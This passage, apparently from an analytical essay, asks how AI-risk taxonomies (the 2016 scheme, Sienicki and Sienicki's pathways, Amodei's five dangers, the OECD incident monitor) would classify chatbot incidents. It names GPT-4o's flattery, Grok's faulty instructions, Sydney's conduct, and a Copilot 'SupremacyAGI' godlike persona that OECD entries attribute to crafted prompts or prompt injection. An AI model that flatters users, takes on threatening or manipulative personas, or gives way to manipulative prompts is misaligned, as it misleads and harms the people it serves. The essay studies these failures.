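Adding persona selection as a fourth root doesn't sort these incidents better than three roots do. At most the last row would move to it, and even there nobody has shown that different pretraining text would have changed the outcome. No developer tested the second requirement in any of the incidents. The third requirement has the most support, since inherited characters help explain what the bad replies were like in every case except the flattery. On the fourth requirement, the developers changed rewards, prompts and filters, and only Musk talked about changing the foundation model.

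The incidents point to a different gap in the 2016 scheme, which covers the objective, its evaluation and the learning process but has no root for the context a developer gives a trained model. The faults in Grok's instructions and web search results were introduced after training. In Grok's case, a root for context would meet the first two requirements more clearly than a root for inherited characters does, because xAI could change the instructions without changing anything else.

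### How later taxonomies would file them

Later schemes mostly classify dangers by who or what causes them, and less by where a fault enters the training process. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cite the 2016 paper for its work on technical failures but use four wider pathways: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment. They designed these for catastrophes, so the pathways fit rude chatbots only loosely. GPT-4o's flattery would probably count as misalignment and, given the testers' doubts, also as organizational failure. Grok's revived instructions would be an organizational failure, and SupremacyAGI would be harmful use. Sydney could go under any heading except harmful use, and would fit competitive deployment best if Microsoft released it early to keep up with ChatGPT. Haste therefore fits this scheme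 much better than the 2016 one, where it makes a poor root.

Amodei's essay lists five dangers: autonomy risks, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 taxonomy, takes personas seriously but doesn't give them their own heading. He discusses them under autonomy risks, as one of several reasons a model might behave badly.

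The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that records AI incidents by the harm they do. The summaries in its entries are AI-generated and don't represent the OECD's official views. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) attributes the godlike persona to malicious manipulation through a crafted prompt. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) also attributes the replies about suicide and PTSD to prompt injection. Microsoft had given that explanation, and Fraser had disputed it.
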